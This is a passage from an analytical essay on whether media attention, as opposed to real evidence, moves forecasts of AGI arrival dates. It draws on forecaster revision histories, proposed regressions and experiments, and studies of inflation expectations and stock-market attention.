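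Alexander compared the answers on 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. The typical expected date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys. He sees this as halfway between keeping a fixed date and always placing the milestone the same number of years away. The shift also matches a non-arrival drift of half a day per day, the rate for someone who spreads their probability evenly over the coming years. It therefore doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic about AI.

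Some respondents hadn't noticed how far AI had already come. In 2019 an AI system called Pluribus beat top poker players, and all three of Alexander's judges agreed that this met the poker milestone. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected the milestone to be reached in 2027. People who missed a result when it came out may first learn of it from later news coverage, so their delayed response to progress can look like a response to hype.

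The 45 repeat respondents could provide a cleaner comparison, but the sample is small. A study of them would have 80% power to detect an average change of about 0.4 times the typical variation in individual changes, or about six years if people's dates typically shifted by 15 years in either direction. The two surveys were also six years apart, so they can't link a change of mind to a particular release or burst of coverage. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is more promising because its members answer repeated surveys. Matching each member's answers would show how many changed their minds between rounds.

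### How much stated reasons reveal

People don't always know why they changed their minds. Lifland's record is valuable partly because he admits this.

| Date | Lifland's median for AGI | Reasons he gives |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Roughly shared another researcher's estimate |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgets exactly, but probably GPT-4 and perhaps Cotra's revision |
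| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Forgets, but partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the team's forecasting model, and higher RE-Bench scores than he expected |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Further results from the forecasting model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Interim results from a new model |

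His forecast moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, and 15 of those years came from the two revisions whose reasons he has partly forgotten. Most of the later changes came at least partly from building or correcting a forecasting model. Such corrections can be sensible, but they can happen even when AI hasn't advanced that month.

Forecasters also influence one another. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo for discussions that contributed to her 2022 revision, Lifland thinks that revision may have influenced him, and Kokotajlo deferred partly to Lifland in 2026. If all three move their forecasts earlier, those changes aren't three independent readings of the evidence.

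Media attention can influence a forecast even when the forecaster sincerely gives another reason. In 2025, the best score on Cybench beat the median forecast by 20 points, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified fell 7 points short. A forecaster could honestly cite either result, depending on how excited about AI she felt after a week of headlines. Attention can also affect when people look at benchmarks. A forecaster who checks METR's chart only after it appears in the news will name the chart as her reason, even though she revised her forecast when she did because of the coverage.

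A reason is easier to check if the forecaster also states what she had expected before. For example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The author had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, and now expected it to be considerably faster. An analyst can compare both expectations with actual progress, although a forecaster may misremember an earlier view unless she wrote it down at the time.

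Better still, forecasters could say in advance how they would respond to particular results. Kokotajlo might write in January that a time horizon above a certain length by June would make his date six months earlier, and that a shorter one would make it three months later. If he then made a much larger revision during a burst of publicity, the time horizon alone would not explain it. The AI Futures Project already comes close to this by publishing its model. Anyone can put new data into the old version and see how much of a revision follows from the data alone, though the team also adjusts the model's results by judgement.

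### Comparing people who read different amounts of news

Individual forecasts would also allow a test that a community median can't provide, because some people see much more AI news than others in the same month. An analyst would ask a few hundred people for their AGI date every month, along with their forecasts for upcoming benchmark results, and record how much AI news each of them read. The formula is

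revision = person effect + month effect + b × personal surprise + c × news exposure + error

The person effect lets each forecaster have a different average revision, including a steady drift to later dates. The month effect removes anything that moves everyone's forecasts equally, such as a major release. Personal surprise is a benchmark result minus the forecaster's own prediction of it.

Suppose Ana reads 5 articles about AI in a quiet month and 20 in a busy one, while Ben reads 5 in both. Neither changes their AGI forecast in the quiet month. In the busy month, Ben moves his forecast one month earlier and Ana moves hers three months earlier. If their personal surprises were the same, Ben's revision shows the busy month's effect on someone whose reading didn't change. Ana's 15 extra articles are associated with the additional two-month shift, so c is about −0.13 months per article.

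Nobody appears to have published such a regression for AGI forecasts. It would have far more observations than the Metaculus series, since 200 people followed for a year provide 2,400 monthly revisions. But many of those people would read the same newsletters and talk to one another, so their revisions would contain much less information than 2,400 independent ones. The month effect also removes any influence that attention has on everyone equally. If friends and colleagues spread the excitement to people who read no news, c will understate the influence of attention.

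A negative c could still mean that heavy readers learned more, and the analyst would need the reversal test to find out whether they had overreacted. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who has just decided that AGI is close will probably read more about it. Measuring exposure before each revision would help, but people may start reading more while still making up their minds. The most informative differences in exposure would be unrelated to a person's interest in AI, such as those caused by a holiday without internet access during the week of a major release.

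## Experiments and evidence from inflation and stock markets

Researchers can test whether AI news changes AGI forecasts by choosing at random who reads it and comparing how far people's dates move. Suppose 400 forecasters each give a date, and a coin toss decides whether each one spends the next hour reading AI news or articles about gardening. If the news readers then move their dates three months earlier on average and the gardening readers one month earlier, the AI news caused a shift of about two months, give or take some random variation.

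A researcher can toss a coin to decide whether each person reads AI news or gardening articles. Both groups live through the same month of AI progress, so progress can't explain a difference between their AGI forecasts, and this includes progress that no benchmark measures. Reverse causation can't explain it either, because people's forecasts don't affect which articles they are given. However, the AI articles may contain facts that the gardening readers don't know. The researcher can solve this by giving both groups a plain list of those facts, so that only the coverage differs.

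### Experiments on beliefs about AI

Experiments that measure how AI news, expert forecasts or benchmark results change when people expect AGI are hard to find, though some may exist. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked people to rate their agreement with statements about AI before and after a short reading. Participants needed a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year of relevant work. None of the readings changed their beliefs significantly.

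This suggests that a short text doesn't easily sway people who know the field. But the scale had only five points, so someone whose AGI date moved from 2034 to 2032 might well give the same rating twice. The readings also presented arguments and evidence, which may affect people differently from a week of headlines.

Another randomised trial, *Anticipating AI*, concerns beliefs about technological progress and decisions about what to learn. Its organisers planned to run it from July 2025 to the end of September 2026. They withheld the design and outcomes from its public registry entry to keep participants from seeing them, so it is unclear whether the trial collects forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

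### Newspaper coverage and inflation forecasts

Economists have run much larger experiments on inflation forecasts. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2022), in *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations*, surveyed nearly 20,000 Americans in 2018. Respondents forecast inflation for the next 12 months, and the researchers then randomly divided them into nine groups. One group received no information. Another read the statement from the latest meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates, and a third read a USA Today article about that meeting. The other groups each received a single fact. Everyone then forecast inflation again, and many also did so three and six months later.

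The table gives the average change in the forecast for five of the groups, in percentage points, compared with the group that received no information.

| What people read | Immediately | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central-bank statement | −1.19 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| USA Today article | −0.44 | −0.12 | +0.09 |
| The central bank's 2% inflation target | −0.99 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
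| Recent rise in gasoline prices | +1.48 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| US population growth of 2% in three years | −0.22 | −0.10 | +0.03 |

The newspaper article lowered forecasts less than half as much as the statement did. Even that may overstate the article's influence, because the population figure, which has almost nothing to do with inflation, also lowered forecasts. Some people apparently moved their forecasts towards any small percentage they had just read. If this happened equally in all groups, the statement's own effect was about 0.98 points and the article's about 0.23.

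Coibion and colleagues think people discounted the article because they distrust the press. In a later survey of more than 28,000 people, respondents rated newspapers as less credible than friends, the government or social media. But the article and the statement also differed in content. Because the researchers could give participants only truthful information, they couldn't present the statement as a newspaper article to test whether the source alone made the difference.

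If AGI forecasters behaved like these households, press coverage of a new model would move them less than the developer's own report on it. But a sober article about interest rates is very different from a front-page story about superintelligence. The gasoline group is a closer parallel to hype. Its members were told that gasoline prices had risen by 6.4% or 11% over three months, depending on when they took the survey. Gasoline makes up about 5% of household spending, so even an 11% rise adds only about half a percentage point to overall inflation. People raised their inflation forecasts by almost three times that much, though they might reasonably have expected higher gasoline prices to push up other prices too.

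The effect of the gasoline figure disappeared within three months, as an overreaction should under the reversal test. But the effects of the more relevant facts also faded and were gone after six months. Respondents seem to have forgotten what they read. Those who had learned the central bank's target remembered it only partly after three months and hardly at all after six.

A reversal can therefore come from forgetting true information as well as from overreacting to hype. This matters most for surveys that ask people for a new AGI date each time. On Metaculus, a forecast stays in place until the user changes it or it expires, so forgetting alone won't reverse it.

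### When coverage spreads expert forecasts

News coverage can also move forecasts by telling people what experts think. Carroll (2003), in *Macroeconomic Expectations of Households and Professional Forecasters*, modelled households as getting their views from news reports of professional forecasts. In each period some households see such a report and adopt the professional forecast, while the others keep their old one. The average household forecast is then

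new average = s × professional forecast + (1 − s) × old average

where s is the share of households that update. Suppose households expect 5% inflation and professionals expect 3%. (These figures are invented.) If a quarter of households update, the average falls to 4.5%. If heavy coverage raises that share to half, it falls to 4%. Carroll found that households did move gradually towards the professional forecasts, and that heavier news coverage brought them closer.

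A regression on such data would show that forecasts change more when there is more coverage. The coverage is making households better informed, so this pattern would not be a sign of hype.

The direction of the change can help to tell the two apart. In Carroll's model, coverage raises household forecasts when professionals expect more inflation than households do, and lowers them when professionals expect less. Similarly, coverage of expert surveys should make AGI forecasts later if the experts' dates are later than the forecasters' own. Hype should make them earlier in either case. An analyst can test this by adding another term to the monthly regression:

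g × attention × (expert date − community date)

If coverage brings forecasters closer to the experts, g is positive. If coverage also makes forecast dates earlier regardless of what the experts think, the ordinary coefficient on attention is negative. The expert and community dates must refer to the same milestone.

Carroll's explanation has weaker support in data on individuals. *News on Inflation and the Epidemiology of Inflation Expectations* examines individual households as well as averages and reports "at best weak support" for the model. Most consumers who changed their expectations did not move them towards the professional forecast. A group's average can therefore approach the professional forecast even if few of its members are adopting it.

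For AGI, it is also unclear whose forecasts people should adopt. Professional inflation forecasters regularly learn how accurate they were, but Sarma and colleagues point out that AI experts necessarily have no track record on AGI. If newspapers mainly quote company leaders, forecasters who read those newspapers may converge on the leaders' dates. If the analyst counted the leaders as experts, the regression would then give a positive g even if their dates were promotional.

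### Searches and share prices

Da, Engelberg and Gao's *In Search of Attention* (2010) examines a case in which attention seems to have moved stock prices without adding lasting information. It uses Google searches for the ticker symbols of 3,606 American companies, such as AAPL for Apple, from January 2004 to June 2008, and compares each company's weekly searches with the median of the previous eight weeks.

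When searches were one standard deviation higher than usual, a company's share price rose about 0.19% more than those of similar companies the following week and another 0.15% the week after. It then lost about 0.29% between the fifth week and the end of the year, which undid most of the earlier gain.

Searches might have predicted the rise because people had noticed something good about the company, such as a popular new product, before the market did. Da and colleagues tested this by adding searches for each company's main product to the regression. Those searches did not predict higher prices, but searches for the ticker symbol still did. Lasting good news also would not easily explain why prices later fell.

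The fall is less certain than the rise. Across all the companies, it narrowly missed statistical significance (t = 1.69, where about 2 is the usual threshold). It was significant among the smaller companies, the only ones whose prices had risen earlier. Even with thousands of shares, the sample contained few separate periods long enough to show a reversal that took most of a year. The record of AGI forecasts has only two main Metaculus questions, which makes such a slow reversal much harder to detect.

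The usual explanation for the price rise is that small investors can buy any share that catches their attention but can mostly sell only shares they already own, so attention brings in more buyers than sellers. This doesn't apply to AGI forecasts, because someone who reads about AI can move their forecast later as easily as earlier. Attention might still shift the community median in one direction through the newcomers it attracts.

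The choice of attention measure also mattered in this study. News coverage predicted price rises only weakly, and of the measures tested, only searches predicted both the rise and the reversal. The pattern was similar among 185 companies going public. Those with larger jumps in searches beforehand gained 17% on their first day, compared with 11% for the others, and prices later fell back where both searches and first-day gains had been high. Earlier work by Liu, Sherman and Zhang found no such reversal after heavy press coverage.

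The AGI test proposed earlier uses only the share of news articles about AI, so it could miss a reversal that follows public searches. An analyst should add search volume as a second measure before looking at the results, and allow for the extra chance of a false positive.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Inflation figures come out every month and investors can see their returns every day, so people get many chances to learn which news misleads them. AGI forecasters may wait years for the outcome. Traders can also profit by betting against an overpriced share, yet the price reversals took months. A mistaken AGI forecast could therefore last longer than the three months the proposed reversal test allows.

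Other differences suggest that attention affects AGI forecasts less than it affects households' inflation forecasts. Fewer than 20% of the households in the inflation experiment knew that the central bank's target was 2%, and almost 40% thought it was 10% or more, so a single fact could change their views a great deal. Most people who forecast AI as a hobby presumably know the basic facts already, so they should learn less from a typical article.

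News about the near future may also have little effect on forecasts for the distant future. In *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations*, Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues gave more than 25,000 Americans information about interest rates. Information about rates this year and next strongly affected their expectations, but information about later years added little. But the parallel with AGI is loose, because a surprising benchmark result can change the expected pace of progress in every later year.

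### An experiment that crosses coverage with evidence

An experiment on AGI forecasters could measure these effects directly. An organisation that tests AI systems would give the researchers a new benchmark result a few days before publishing it, so participants couldn't already know it. A random half of the participants would see the result beside the score forecasters had expected. The participants would then be randomly split again, with half reading five real, excited articles about AI and the other half reading five about railways.

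All participants would get a plain list of the facts in the AI articles. The researchers would also tell everyone how much coverage those events had received, because a forecaster might reasonably take heavy coverage as a sign that an event matters. The railway articles should mention about as many future years as the AI articles, in case people move their forecasts towards any date they have just read.

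The table uses invented figures to show what three explanations predict. Each figure is the number of months by which the average forecast date for AGI moves earlier.

| Participants see | Only evidence matters | Only coverage matters | Coverage strengthens the response to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benchmark result | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| AI articles | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 5 |

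The last column shows why the researchers need all four groups. On average, people who read the AI articles move their dates a month and a half further than those who don't, but the whole difference comes from people who also saw the benchmark result. The monthly regression has no term for this combination, so it would split the effect between surprise and attention.

Every group is given the facts reported in the articles, so any additional effect of reading the articles themselves is hype as defined here, whether or not it later reverses. A second survey after three months would show how long the effect lasts. If people who saw only the benchmark result move partly back toward their original forecast dates, they may have forgotten the result. A larger move back among people who also read the articles would suggest that the coverage had made them overreact.

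Such an experiment could be fairly small. If individual revisions typically vary by 15% of the time remaining until AGI, about 280 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an average coverage effect of 5%, the threshold proposed earlier for the monthly regression. If coverage had no effect, about 380 would usually be enough to show that any effect was below 5%. Detecting a 5% difference in how strongly people respond to the benchmark result with and without the articles would take about 1,130 participants. The researchers should recruit extra people, since the number of usable answers in the inflation experiment fell by a third within three months.

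The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that would suit this purpose. Every month the institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and high-performing forecasters, so researchers could check whether the scientists respond differently from the others. The experiment should include only some of the panel's members, because it could otherwise distort the institute's own record of changing views.

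The question about AGI should have the same wording every time, because answers depend heavily on how it is worded. The inflation researchers changed the form of their question after the reading to avoid asking for the same answer twice. For AGI, collecting the initial forecasts a week before the reading would be a safer way to handle the repetition.

Another group could read a real expert forecast instead of news. Some participants may already know the forecast. Roth and Wohlfart (2018) raise this question about households and professional forecasts of economic growth. Asking participants first what they think experts predict would separate those who already knew the forecast from those who ignored it.

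An hour of assigned reading is very different from months of headlines and conversations. Metaculus could test longer exposure by hiding the news articles beside its AGI questions from a random half of its users for six months. Those users would still see the community median, which would partly reflect the other half's revisions, so the comparison would understate the effect of coverage unless Metaculus also hid the median from both groups.
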